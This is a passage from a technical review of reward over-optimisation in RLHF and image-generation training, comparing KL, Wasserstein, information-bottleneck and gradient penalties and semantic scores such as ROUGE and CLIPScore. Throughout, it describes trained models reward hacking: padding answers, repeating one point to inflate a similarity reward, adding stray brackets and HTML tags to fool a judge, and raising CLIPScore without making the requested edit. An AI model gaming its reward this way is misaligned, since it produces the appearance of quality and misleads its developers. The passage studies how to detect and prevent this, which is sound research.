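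The advantage was smaller with other models. The Wasserstein penalty won 56.0% of comparisons against a KL penalty with Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat on HH-RLHF, and 53.2% with Gemma-7B on TL;DR. In a separate test on 5,000 programming problems, CodeGemma-7B solved 8.79% at the first attempt with the Wasserstein penalty and 8.32% with the KL penalty, a difference of about 24 problems. The reward in this test came from running the code, so the small gain can't be due to better protection against a learned reward model's errors.

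#### How much of the gain comes from meaning

The α-divergence, which uses no information about meaning, achieved almost all of the Wasserstein penalty's gain over KL on MT-Bench (0.26 out of 0.27), but it did much worse than KL on summaries.

The tests of individual settings are also hard to reconcile with a purely semantic explanation. On TL;DR, Na and colleagues got a win rate of 60.8% against KL with 10 rounds of the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm. The win rate fell to 53.6% with 30 rounds, which should give a more accurate distance, and to 55.6% with costs based on embeddings from the larger Gemma-7B. These drops could be noise, but then some of the original advantage could be noise too. The paper's tests don't include a direct control, which would shuffle the costs among the tokens to remove their meaning while leaving the rest of the method unchanged.

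Na and colleagues checked whether the Wasserstein penalty reflects similarity in meaning by comparing answers from the trained policy and the reference policy using BERTScore, an automatic measure of text similarity. Answers with a lower penalty were only slightly more similar. The correlation was 0.22 on TL;DR and 0.17 on HH-RLHF, compared with 0.17 and 0.02 for the KL penalty. Even a correlation of 0.22 means that the penalty explains about 5% of the variation in similarity.

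We should expect a weak relationship, because the method compares single tokens at a single position. "Bread goes stale faster in the fridge" and "In the fridge, bread goes stale faster" mean the same thing but begin with unrelated words, while "faster" and "slower" probably have similar embeddings because they appear in similar sentences. The penalty could therefore be high for a harmless change of word order and low for a change that reverses the meaning. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, also argue that similar tokens don't guarantee similar meaning. They instead penalise differences between the internal representations of the policy and the reference model, and report consistent improvements across several models and tasks.

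#### Optimisation pressure

The main results compare policies after one pass through the training data, each at its best value of β. A sweep over β on HH-RLHF comes closest to testing the policies under rising optimisation pressure, since a smaller β lets the policy move further. The Wasserstein policies beat the supervised model over a wide range of β, whereas training with the other penalties was stable only in narrow ranges.

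This suggests that the method is easier to tune, but the same β can apply different pressure under different penalties, because each has its own units. Na and colleagues don't plot the judge's verdicts against the reward model's score or the distance the policy moved, so we can't tell from the published results whether the method does more than early stopping, which is all that the KL penalty achieved in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The Wasserstein penalty also tended to penalise less than the KL penalty once Na and colleagues put the two on a common scale, so the two policies may simply have stopped at different distances.

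### Anchoring the reward and anchoring the policy

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues attribute over-optimisation to a policy overfitting to the inaccuracies of a reward model, whether explicit or implicit. An anchor on the reward is meant to correct those inaccuracies. In the toy example about bread, the padded answer's reward is 0.6 higher than the direct answer's, although the direct answer is better. If the reward anchor removed that difference, the policy would have no incentive to pad, however long it trained. An anchor on the policy leaves the difference in place but penalises the policy for the changes needed to gain the extra reward.

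How well that works depends on the form of the penalty. In the example of the cat picture, a reward model might overrate "table" by some amount and score the other two words equally. The table gives the probability that the optimal policy would then write "table" when β = 0.5.

| Overrating of "table" | With a KL penalty | With a Wasserstein penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 10% | 5% |
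| 0.6 | 15% | nearly 100% |

Under a KL penalty, the error's influence on the policy grows gradually with the size of the error. Under a Wasserstein penalty, the error has no effect on the policy as long as it is smaller than β times the transport cost, here 0.5, and the policy exploits it almost completely once it is larger. The entropy term hardly softens this jump at λ = 100. Real training wouldn't reach these optima exactly, and β has a different scale in each column, but the contrast between a gradual increase and a jump remains.

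The two penalties also treat rare text differently. The KL penalty for making a word certain is 3 nats if the reference policy wrote it 5% of the time, and 13.8 nats if it wrote it once in a million. The Wasserstein penalty depends on how far the word is from the alternatives in meaning, however rare it is. Reward models are likely to be least reliable on text unlike their training data, so the KL penalty is strictest where the reward is least trustworthy. Na and colleagues' limit of 512 neighbours may block some of the changes that a pure Wasserstein penalty would allow.

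An advantage of anchoring the policy is that it doesn't require a semantic score that can tell good answers from bad ones. The reference policy only has to be a reasonable place to stay near. But the anchor holds back improvements as well as exploits. If the reference policy wrongly says that bread keeps longer in the fridge, the anchor penalises correcting that mistake about as much as it would penalise introducing it if the reference policy had been right. The anchor also leaves the reward model unchanged, so it gives no protection if a developer later uses that model for best-of-N selection.

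## When the semantic score itself is optimised

The last of the four premises behind semantic anchors is that they still help when a policy is optimised to produce high-scoring answers. Once a semantic score is part of the reward, training favours any change that raises it, even one that doesn't improve the answer. The earliest clear case of this involved a score that compares words.

### Word overlap in summarisation

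ROUGE scores a summary by how many words, or short runs of words, it shares with a summary that a person wrote. Suppose the person wrote "My boyfriend lied to my sister". The summary "My sister lied to my boyfriend" contains the same six words and four of the five pairs of neighbouring words, so it scores almost perfectly even though it reverses the story. "My partner misled my sister" is correct, but it shares only three words and one pair. A learned reward handles this kind of error much better. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of people in human-written summaries, their smaller reward model scored the original higher 92.9% of the time and the larger one 97.2%.

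*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* tested ROUGE as a target for best-of-N selection. As N increased, the quality of the selected summaries peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level than with any of the paper's reward models, including an early one trained on about three quarters of the data. ROUGE gives a perfect score to the human-written reference summary, which is usually decent. But best-of-N chooses among summaries that only partly match the reference, and among those, sharing more words with it doesn't necessarily make a summary better.

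ROUGE also became less informative even when nobody was optimising it. On pairs of summaries from models that had only imitated examples, it matched labellers' choices about 57% of the time. On pairs from a policy trained against the learned reward, this fell to chance, or about 50%, while the reward model still matched them 62% of the time. Some of the fall is because these pairs were harder to judge, as noted earlier. Even so, a developer using ROUGE as an anchor would have got almost no useful signal from it by the end of training.

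### Similarity to a human critique

Embeddings and language models can compare meanings much better than ROUGE, but a policy can exploit them too. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found this when training reward models that write a critique of two answers and then name the better one. Developers usually train such models with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for naming the answer that people preferred. With only two options, the model can often be right for a bad reason. In one example, it correctly preferred an answer about the French Revolution but praised its structure and called both answers factually correct, whereas the human critic had pointed out historical errors in the other answer. Among correct choices, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's critiques were flawed, as were 44% of those from a specialised model with 7 billion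 parameters.

The team therefore added a bonus for critiques that resemble the human one. A separate language model, GPT-5 mini, extracts the main arguments from both critiques and counts the matches. There are three ways to turn the counts into a score. Recall is the share of the human's points that the model also makes, and precision is the share of the model's points that match the human's. F1 combines the two:

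F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table gives invented cases in which the human critique makes two points.

| Model's critique | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two points, one of which matches | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Twenty points, which cover both of the human's | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| One matching point made four times, and one other point | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

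Wang and colleagues first used recall. The model learned to write very many critical points, which raised its training reward but lowered its accuracy on benchmarks. F1 removes that incentive, as the second row shows. But when they trained for longer with F1, the model learned to repeat the same point. Its critiques became extremely long, the similarity reward rose implausibly high, and the model chose the better answer less often. The third row shows one way repetition could increase the reward. The bonus requires an F1 above 0.5, so if GPT-5 mini counts every repetition as a match, repeating one good point is enough to get the bonus. In response, the team told GPT-5 mini to check for repeated arguments before scoring.

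A test on fixed examples before training did not reveal the problem. The team labelled 49 critiques as sound or unsound and checked how well each measure reproduced the labels. A version of recall was the most accurate, matching 46 labels with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. The best version of F1 matched 45.

They also withheld the bonus whenever the model named the wrong answer. The reward was

- 0 for a wrong choice;
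- 1 for a correct choice with a dissimilar critique;
- 1 + λ for a correct choice with a similar critique, where λ is at most 1.

This rule stopped a model from making up for bad judgements with critiques that sounded human. Without it, the similarity reward stagnated or fell late in training. The effect on accuracy was smaller than the paper suggests. It reports an average of 64.8% over seven benchmarks for the full method, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%. The average was 62.8% without the rule and 61.6% without any similarity bonus.

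#### The finished reward model

The similarity score helped more when it was used to train a reward model than when it was optimised directly. After training, developers could use the reward model to score new answers without needing a human critique for comparison. Wang and colleagues compared it with a reward model trained only on preference labels, using each for best-of-N selection of programs written by a small language model. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval+, which runs each program against tests and so provides a gold measure that doesn't depend on a reward model's scores.

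| Programs drawn | Labels only | Labels and critique similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.13 | 77.13 |
| 2 | 76.30 | 76.95 |
| 4 | 75.77 | 81.04 |
| 8 | 75.00 | 85.98 |

The programs selected by the labels-only reward model got slightly worse as N grew. HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, so the two-point fall could be chance, but the 11-point gap between the reward models at N = 8 is less likely to be. On mathematics problems, the answers selected by both reward models improved with N, and the gap at N = 8 was only 1.6 points. The team also used each reward model to train a policy. Averaged over four judges, the policy trained with the similarity-based reward model won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%, and it wrote shorter answers.

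This is some of the best evidence for a semantic score. The new policies could exploit only the errors that the reward model had learned. But eight draws is light optimisation pressure, and the comparison doesn't extend to an N at which the better reward model starts to fail.

### CLIPScore as a reward and as a check

In image generation, the usual semantic score is CLIPScore, normally the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of an image and a text. Developers use it as a reward, as a regulariser alongside another reward, and as a check on training that optimises something else.

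Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *FASTER*, used it as a reward for editing pictures. Their method trains a small network for each picture to move it towards a target distribution. If s is the original picture and y an edited one, both in the compressed form that the image generator uses, the log-probability of y under that target is

γ · log p(y) − (α/2) · |y − s|² + β · r(y) + constant.

Here p(y) is how plausible the picture is according to the image generator, r is the reward, and γ, α and β are weights. The middle term penalises departures from the original.

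In one example, the request was to add sunglasses to a face. Optimising CLIPScore raised the score from 0.223 to 0.356, but no sunglasses appeared. An alternative reward, described below, produced sunglasses with a CLIPScore of only 0.271. Choosing between the two pictures by CLIPScore would therefore have meant picking the one without sunglasses.

A single picture can't show how often this happens, but the averages give some reason for concern. Over 300 facial edits, FASTER reached a mean CLIPScore of 0.354, compared with 0.265 for the best of six competing methods, so the failed sunglasses edit, at 0.356, would look like a typical success. FASTER ranked first of the seven methods on ImageReward but sixth on HPSv2, two learned preference scores that it did not optimise.

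CLIPScore was more useful when it wasn't being optimised, because it helped to reveal over-optimisation of a different reward. Zhou and colleagues also edited pictures to raise ImageReward, using several reward strengths and increasing amounts of optimisation. At moderate strengths, more optimisation raised ImageReward while CLIPScore and two other held-out scores recovered or stayed high. At the highest strength, ImageReward gained little more, and all three held-out scores got worse as optimisation continued. The curves average only three pictures, with one run per setting, which is too little data to locate the peak precisely.

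CLIPScore can therefore be a fair check but a poor target. A high value usually means that a picture fits the text, as long as nobody has selected the picture for its score. Optimisation finds the exceptions, which are pictures that score highly without fitting the text. Once developers add CLIPScore to the reward, they also lose it as a check and need another measure to detect failure.

### Changes that leave an embedding unchanged

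An encoder represents a picture using far fewer numbers than the picture contains, so some different pictures must share an embedding. Suppose a picture has three pixels with brightness 5, 3 and 4, and an encoder outputs two numbers, the sum of the first two pixels and the value of the third. The embedding is (8, 4). Adding 3 to the first pixel and subtracting 3 from the second changes the picture to (8, 0, 4) but leaves the embedding at (8, 4). The change (3, −3, 0) is in the encoder's null space, the set of changes that don't affect its output. No reward computed from this embedding alone can encourage or discourage such a change.

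*ReDiF* (Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee, 2025) proves a version of this for real encoders, which aren't linear. For any picture, there are directions in which a small change has no first-order effect on the embedding, and hence none on the reward. If the picture has D numbers and the embedding has d, there are at least D − d independent directions like this. For example, a 64 by 64 colour picture has 12,288 numbers, so an encoder with 768 outputs leaves at least 11,520 directions unconstrained.

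Adding a second encoder helps if its null space is different. Suppose the second encoder outputs the first pixel and the sum of the other two. It maps the original picture to (5, 7) and the altered one to (8, 4), so its embedding changes even though the first encoder's did not. No change to the three pixels leaves both embeddings the same. But cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so doubling the brightness of every pixel would not affect the score from either encoder. For real pictures, the shared null space also remains large, since four encoders with 768 outputs each would leave at least 9,216 of the 12,288 directions unmeasured.

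Much of this freedom is harmless or even welcome, because a good semantic score should ignore film grain and the exact position of a blade of grass. The reward doesn't push a policy towards changes that don't affect the score. The danger is that it also doesn't penalise them when they come from something else, such as another term in the reward or random drift during training.

The sunglasses failure had a different cause. CLIPScore rose by more than half, so the changes were not in CLIP's null space. They moved the embedding strongly towards the text without producing what the text described. The null-space argument explains how an encoder used as an anchor can miss a harmful change, but not how one used as a target can reward a useless change.

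#### A semantic reward that mostly worked

Tighkhorshid and colleagues used embedding similarity as the entire reward and still got good results. They trained a fast 8-step image generator to imitate a slow 256-step one. Both start from the same random noise, and the reward is the similarity between their finished pictures, as measured by one or more frozen encoders. The table gives FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real pictures; lower is better. "Four measures" means CLIP, two other image encoders and LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference.

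| Generator | FID |
|---|---|
| Slow generator, 256 steps | 13.74 |
| Slow generator cut to 8 steps | 35.04 |
| Trained with CLIP similarity | 18.84 |
| Trained with all four measures | 18.60 |

Cutting the number of steps lowered quality, and training recovered about three quarters of the loss. One reason may be that the score compares a picture with another picture instead of with a few words. The slow generator's picture gets the highest possible reward and is a good picture, whereas the picture with the highest CLIPScore for "sunglasses" might not be a sensible one. The fast generator also starts close to the slow generator's picture because it begins with the same weights.

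Even when the semantic score itself was optimised, the reward kept rising after quality had stopped improving. With the 64-pixel generator, FID was nearly flat between 3,200 and 6,400 training samples, so quality levelled off but did not measurably decline. With Stable Diffusion, a larger generator, training beyond the planned 320 samples produced visible artefacts. The smaller generator had a KL penalty and Stable Diffusion had none, which may account for some of the difference. The team used FID on held-out images to decide when to stop, because the reward did not show when quality had stopped improving.

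Using four measures instead of CLIP alone lowered FID by 0.24, far less than the variation between training runs (about 2). With Stable Diffusion, it lowered FID by 1.1, slightly more than the variation between those runs. The authors consider several encoders more robust than one, but report that using several only partly prevents reward hacking. We would expect this if the encoders' null spaces overlap a good deal.

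The method of optimisation mattered more. Reinforcement learning uses only the value of the reward, whereas an optimiser that follows the encoder's gradient can find the pixel changes that raise the score fastest. With the same CLIP reward, following the gradient gave a worse FID than reinforcement learning (21.72 against 18.84, and 31.82 against 27.42 with Stable Diffusion). The two procedures also differed in other ways, such as how much of the generation process the gradient covered, so the gap does not measure exploitation alone. FASTER also follows reward gradients, which may have made the sunglasses failure more likely.

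### CLIP beside a preference reward

Most proposals for semantic anchors add the score to a reward model's output rather than using it alone. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct test in image generation. They fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, with several rewards. Their benchmark, UniGenBench, has 600 prompts with up to five specific requirements each, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judges whether a picture meets them. The table also shows two of the benchmark's categories and two other measures, neither of which served as a reward.

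| Training reward | UniGenBench | Style | Layout | T2I-CompBench | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 83.90 | 71.83 | 48.17 | 1.27 |
| HPSv2 | 58.77 | 75.20 | 67.91 | 46.77 | 1.34 |
| HPSv2 + CLIP | 61.81 | 84.92 | 71.07 | 49.18 | 1.30 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.62 | 86.10 | 73.51 | 50.20 | 1.38 |
| Pairwise comparisons | 69.46 | 88.40 | 77.61 | 51.85 | 1.44 |

Training on HPSv2, a learned preference score, produced oversaturated pictures that followed the prompt less well than those of the starting model. Adding CLIP to the reward reversed this loss in the overall score, but the result was only half a point above the starting model. The pictures were still partly oversaturated, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the combination reduces reward hacking without eliminating it.

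ImageReward scores rose when optimising for HPSv2 made the pictures less faithful, and fell slightly when adding the CLIP anchor made them more faithful again. Judged by ImageReward alone, the anchor would have looked harmful. Preference models trained on similar human choices can evidently share an error, so one is a weak test of another.

In the bottom row, a reward model compares the pictures generated for a prompt two at a time, and each picture's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Without a separate semantic score, this method improved faithfulness far more than adding CLIP to HPSv2 did. When Wang and colleagues added CLIP to the pairwise reward as well, UniGenBench rose from 69.46 to 70.02 and GenEval, another test of whether pictures match their prompts, rose from 70.53 to 71.26. Image-quality scores fell slightly. The gains on both tests are close to the noise, since the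 paper gives two UniGenBench scores for the untrained FLUX.1-dev, 61.30 and 60.97, which differ by 0.33.

#### Why the nominal weight can mislead

CLIP may have added so little to the pairwise reward because it had hardly any weight. The training method, GRPO, converts the rewards of a group of pictures into advantages:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the reward's scale. Wang and colleagues blame this step for much of the reward hacking they saw. If eight pictures have almost identical scores, the division turns tiny and possibly meaningless differences into strong training signals.

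The influence of each term in a combined reward depends on how much that term varies within a group. Suppose HPSv2 and CLIP scores are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 0.01. If we add them, each contributes half of the variance. If we then replace HPSv2 with win rates, eight pictures in a consistent order have win rates of 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.33. CLIP now contributes about 0.1% of the variance, although its weight hasn't changed. To restore its earlier influence, a developer would have to multiply the CLIP score by 33.

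If the team added the raw scores in both experiments, this could explain much of why the gain was 3.0 points with HPSv2 but 0.6 with the pairwise reward. Tighkhorshid and colleagues make the same point about adding preferences to their reward: the effect of an added term depends on its weight times its spread, relative to the spread of the main reward. The pairwise reward may also have already judged the match between prompt and picture well enough to leave CLIP little to correct.

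### Comparing the right prompt with a contrasting one

A picture can gain reward from features that score well under any prompt, such as vivid colours. One remedy is to score the picture under the right prompt and subtract its score under a contrasting one. If extra saturation raises both scores by 2, the difference doesn't change, so the policy gets no extra reward.

The reward that produced the sunglasses works this way. Zhou and colleagues call it the Editing Term:

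E = average of log [p(x | target description) / p(x | source description)].

The source description fits the original picture, and the target description includes the requested change. The probabilities come from the image generator, and x is the edited picture with random noise added. The noise is strong because image generators determine a picture's content and layout while it is still very noisy. The method runs the generator under both descriptions and uses the difference between its predictions to find the direction in which to change the picture. It therefore doesn't need a separate encoder such as CLIP.

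Subtraction removes only what the two scores share. A dark smudge around the eyes might make "a man with sunglasses" more probable and "a man" less so, and the term would reward it. The difference also has no natural stopping point. Suppose one number describes how dark the area around the eyes is. Under the source description it follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and under the target description the mean is 1. The log ratio is then

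−(x − 1)²/2 + x²/2 = x − 1/2,

which keeps increasing with x. Real sunglasses are most probable at x = 1, but the term gives x = 5 a much higher reward.

Something else must therefore limit how far the picture moves from the original. If the term has weight η and the penalty for departing from the original is αx²/2, the best value is x = η/α. Equal weights give x = 1, which is right, but making η five times α gives x = 5, which exaggerates the request. In this example, the ratio of the weights determines how far the picture moves in the direction given by the contrast.

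There is little evidence that contrasting prompts prevent over-optimisation. Zhou and colleagues show pictures from successive stages of optimisation with the Editing Term, but their plots of several scores against the amount of optimisation are for ImageReward. A proper test would plot both human judgements of the edits and the CLIPScore reward against η.

### When a semantic score can act as an anchor

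The toy example about bread showed that a semantic score can correct a reward model only where the two have different errors, and only within a range of weights. That range can be empty. Suppose oversaturating a picture raises the preference reward by 2 and lowers the semantic score by 0.5. Oversaturation then lowers the combined reward only if k, the weight on the semantic score, is above 4. If a strange texture raises the semantic score by 1 and lowers the preference reward by 3, k must also be below 3, so no single weight prevents both exploits.

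Optimising CLIPScore with no preference reward, as in the sunglasses example, is like making k infinitely large. The penalty for changing the picture is then the only part of the reward that discourages such textures.

CLIP was not an ideal model to pair with HPSv2. HPSv2 is itself a CLIP model fine-tuned on human choices, so the two probably share many errors. That may be one reason the pictures stayed partly oversaturated, though the weight could also have been too low.

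Keeping the semantic score out of the policy's reward avoids some of these problems. For instance, Sem-DPO computes its similarity weights once before training, so the policy can't raise them by changing what it writes. If a semantic score is used to train a reward model, the policy can't exploit the original score directly, but it can still exploit the reward model's learned approximation of that score, along with the reward model's other errors.

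A frozen score can become inaccurate as the policy changes. In the critique experiments, only 36,000 of the 164,000 training pairs had human critiques, so Wang and colleagues trained a second model to predict the similarity reward for the rest. This model's accuracy declined steadily during training when they froze it, but it stayed accurate when they kept updating it on new critiques for the pairs that had human ones. In a smaller trial, updating the model rather than freezing it raised the final reward model's average accuracy from 54.9% to 55.5% with one base model and from 62.7% to 63.6% with another. Updating too aggressively lowered accuracy with the first base model to 54.1%.

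## Regularisers that use no semantic score

A semantic anchor is worth adding only if it works better than simpler regularisers or improves results when combined with them. Several methods try to prevent over-optimisation without measuring meaning. They have mostly been tested by running reinforcement learning until an ordinary reward model failed. Nobody has reported such a test for the Semantic Alignment Score (SAS).

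### Keeping the reward model able to write

The layer that developers add to turn a language model into a reward model starts with random weights, so early training can distort the internal representations, or hidden states, that the language model learned from a vast amount of text. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the language model's old output layer, which predicts the next token, alongside the new one. Both layers read the same hidden states, and the model trains on both tasks at once:

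loss = (1 − α) · preference loss + α · text-generation loss.

In the version that worked best overall, the text-generation loss is −log σ(β · log π(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability that the old output layer gives to the preferred answer. Because a whole answer has a very low probability, this loss is almost exactly −β · log π(y|x), the usual loss for imitating examples. The reward model must therefore keep the kind of representation it would need to write the preferred answer. The loss includes no score for how well the answer fits the prompt, although predicting an answer from its prompt requires some representation of how the two are related.

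The team derived this loss by imagining a reward model trained against a policy that maximises its scores. In the derivation, the reward fully determines the policy, but the real model has two separate output layers. The derivation therefore motivates the loss but doesn't prove that it works.

The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of reward models based on Gemma-2B and trained on 40,000 preference pairs. The first column shows accuracy on held-out pairs from the training source, and the other two show accuracy on pairs from other sources.

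| Reward model | Same source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| Ordinary training | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Ensemble of three | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
| With text-generation loss | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

Ordinary training scored 5 points higher than training with frozen hidden states on the training source, but less than 2 points higher on the other sets, so most of the gain didn't transfer. The text-generation loss helped most on HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It still added 6.4 points there with 400,000 pairs.

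Yang and colleagues also tested for over-optimisation. A gold reward model labelled 20,000 pairs, and proxies trained on those labels picked the best of up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. With a 7-billion-parameter proxy, ordinary training reached a gold score of only about 0.5, and the score levelled off or fell beyond 4 nats of KL divergence. With the text-generation loss, the gold score reached 1.5. Under PPO with ordinary proxies, the gold score began to fall early in training while the proxy score rose, whereas with regularised proxies the gold score kept rising. The method still worked when the team flipped a quarter of the labels.

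The gold model and the 7-billion-parameter proxies all started from Mistral-7B. A regulariser that preserves what a proxy inherited from Mistral could therefore improve the proxy's agreement with the gold model just because the two share a base model. But the improvement also appeared with proxies based on Gemma-2B, which makes this explanation less likely.

### Compressing an answer before scoring it

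Miao and colleagues limit how much information about an answer reaches the scoring layer. Their reward model, InfoRM, converts the answer into a list of numbers, each with a mean m and a standard deviation s. It adds random noise of that size and computes the reward from the result. The training loss is the ordinary preference loss plus β times an information cost, which for each number is

(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²) / 2 nats.

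This penalty is the KL divergence from a standard normal distribution. A number with m = 0 and s = 1 for every answer adds no penalty, while one with m = 2 and s = 0.5 adds 2.3 nats. Training therefore keeps a feature only if it improves the prediction of preferences by more than the penalty it adds.

The bottleneck can remove features that predict preferences weakly or by coincidence. It can't distinguish a labeller's bias, such as a strong preference for long answers, from real quality, because both help predict the labels.

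Distances in the compressed space can also help identify hacked answers. Miao and colleagues had GPT-4 mark answers as hacked if they were too cautious, missed the point, or were wordy or repetitive. These answers lay far from the starting policy's answers by Mahalanobis distance, which measures each deviation relative to the usual spread in that direction. If one number normally varies by 1 and another by 0.1, a shift of 0.5 counts as 0.5 in the first and 5 in the second. In a test with one language model and one dataset, neither Euclidean nor cosine distance clearly separated the hacked answers. A semantic measure of drift based on cosine similarity might therefore miss them too, although an ordinary embedding space could behave differently from this learned one.

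The team penalises the distance during training, so the policy maximises r − γ · distance. They also track the share of answers whose distance would have a probability below 1% among the starting policy's answers. This share rose sharply when reward hacking began, so developers can use it to decide when to stop training without any gold reward. However, the share could also rise if the policy learned a new and better kind of answer, which would be a false alarm.

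They trained policies with PPO from four language models and had GPT-4 compare the answers. With an ordinary reward model and no KL penalty, the win rate fell sharply late in training. With InfoRM, it held steady on requests for help but fell somewhat on prompts that test harmlessness. Adding the distance penalty reduced that decline. The table compares InfoRM policies trained with the distance penalty against those trained with a KL penalty. Each cell gives the percentages won and lost, and the rest were ties.

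| Language model | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 57.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 24.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.7 / 15.9 | 33.3 / 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2 / 17.0 | 31.6 / 27.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 62.4 / 16.8 | 32.0 / 26.0 |

The distance penalty clearly beat the KL penalty on requests for help, but only narrowly on harmlessness. For two of the four language models, InfoRM without either penalty did slightly worse on harmlessness than an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. GPT-4 both determined which answers counted as hacked and judged the final policies, so these two pieces of evidence aren't independent.

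The gains barely show up in accuracy on held-out preference pairs. For Llama2-7B, accuracy on the helpfulness pairs was 73.6% with ordinary training and 73.7% with the bottleneck. But accuracy on RewardBench rose from 64.9% to 68.7%.

### Steering the policy towards flat regions

Some of a reward model's mistakes may be narrow. A particular string of brackets might raise the score, for instance, while a slightly different one does nothing. If a policy's reward falls steeply when its parameters change a little, it may be exploiting such a mistake. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore penalise steepness. The policy maximises

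J − γ · |∇J|²,

where J is its average proxy reward and ∇J is the gradient of J with respect to the policy's parameters.

The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, however sharp, but training moves around near the top and is rarely exactly on it. Close to a peak, the reward falls off roughly as aφ²/2, where φ is the distance from the top and a is the sharpness. The squared gradient is then a²φ², so at the same distance from the top, a peak ten times as sharp gets a hundred times the penalty.

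To apply the penalty, the team computes the gradient, takes a small trial step along it, computes the gradient again and uses the difference between the two. In one experiment this raised the time for each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers.

#### Why flatness might mean accuracy

Suppose the true rewards of two similar answers never differ by more than D, but the proxy sometimes separates such answers by more than K. The proxy must be wrong about those pairs. Ackermann and colleagues prove that its average preference loss then exceeds the true reward's by at least

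2 · (σ(K) − σ(D))² · P,

where P is the share of such pairs among the policy's answers. With K = 3, D = 0.5 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.02. They also show that a flat maximum makes such pairs rarer, though the proof assumes continuous actions instead of words.

The argument depends on a measure of how similar two answers are, which the team suggests should reflect meaning rather than formatting. The method computes no semantic score, but its justification relies on the same assumption as the ceiling on reward margins, that answers close in meaning are close in quality. The earlier example of the 10 mg and 100 mg doses is a counterexample to this assumption.

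The learned reward can also be wrong in flat regions. For example, a general bias towards longer answers may make the reward rise smoothly with length, with no sharp peak for the penalty to detect. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty could favour flat but incorrect maxima and even cause reward hacking, although they did not observe this.

#### Comparison with a KL penalty

The first test used AlpacaFarm requests and Qwen2.5 policies of three sizes. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to reference answers.

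| Regulariser | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| None | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

The gradient penalty did better than the KL penalty when the team tuned the strength of each regulariser and stopped each run early. The improvement was small for the two smaller policies. GPT-4.1 Nano had also supplied the preference labels, so the evaluation would count any artefact it favours as quality.

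The second test had an exact gold measure. The policies attempted school maths problems, and a small language model with access to the correct answers scored their work. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

| Regulariser | 0.5B | 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| None | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without a regulariser, the larger policy lost nearly all of its ability to solve the problems. Hacking included excess brackets and new HTML tags. The gradient penalty beat the KL penalty by 12 to 17 points, and for the smaller policy the gap was much larger than the variation across three training runs. This is strong evidence that the gradient penalty reduces over-optimisation in which odd formatting raises a weak judge's scores, but weaker evidence that it reduces artefacts such as flattery.

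Ackermann and colleagues also tried resetting the KL penalty's reference policy to the current policy at intervals. They found that, late in each interval, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's answers. In summarisation with Pythia-1B, a small open language model, resets gave higher gold scores than any fixed KL strength. A regulariser can therefore do more than early stopping, although the KL penalty in Gao and colleagues' experiments did not.

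### Discounting answers whose reward is fragile

In group-based reinforcement learning, an error in the sign of an answer's advantage A (here its reward minus the group's average) pushes the policy the wrong way. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measure how easily the sign could flip. The reward model's last layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of the answer's features, h. If h̄ is the group's average, the smallest change to those weights that could flip the sign has size

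Δ = |A| / |h − h̄|.

Training then multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε sets how cautious it is.

Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 0.6, but their features lie 2 and 6 units from the group's average. Their values of Δ are 0.3 and 0.1. If ε = 0.15, the multipliers are 0.5 and −0.5, and the advantages become 0.3 and −0.3. Training makes the second answer less probable, even though the reward model scored it above average.

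When multiplied out, the formula subtracts ε · |h − h̄| from the size of the advantage. For answers above the group's average, this penalises unusual features, much like Miao and colleagues' distance penalty. For answers below the average, it has the opposite effect, because training discourages answers with unusual features less.

The table gives percentage win rates against reference answers, as judged by the gold model that labelled the training pairs. "Best rival" is the highest win rate among an ensemble and two other published methods.

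| Task and policy | Starting policy | Ordinary training | Best rival | Sign robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia-1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 78.3 | 66.0 |
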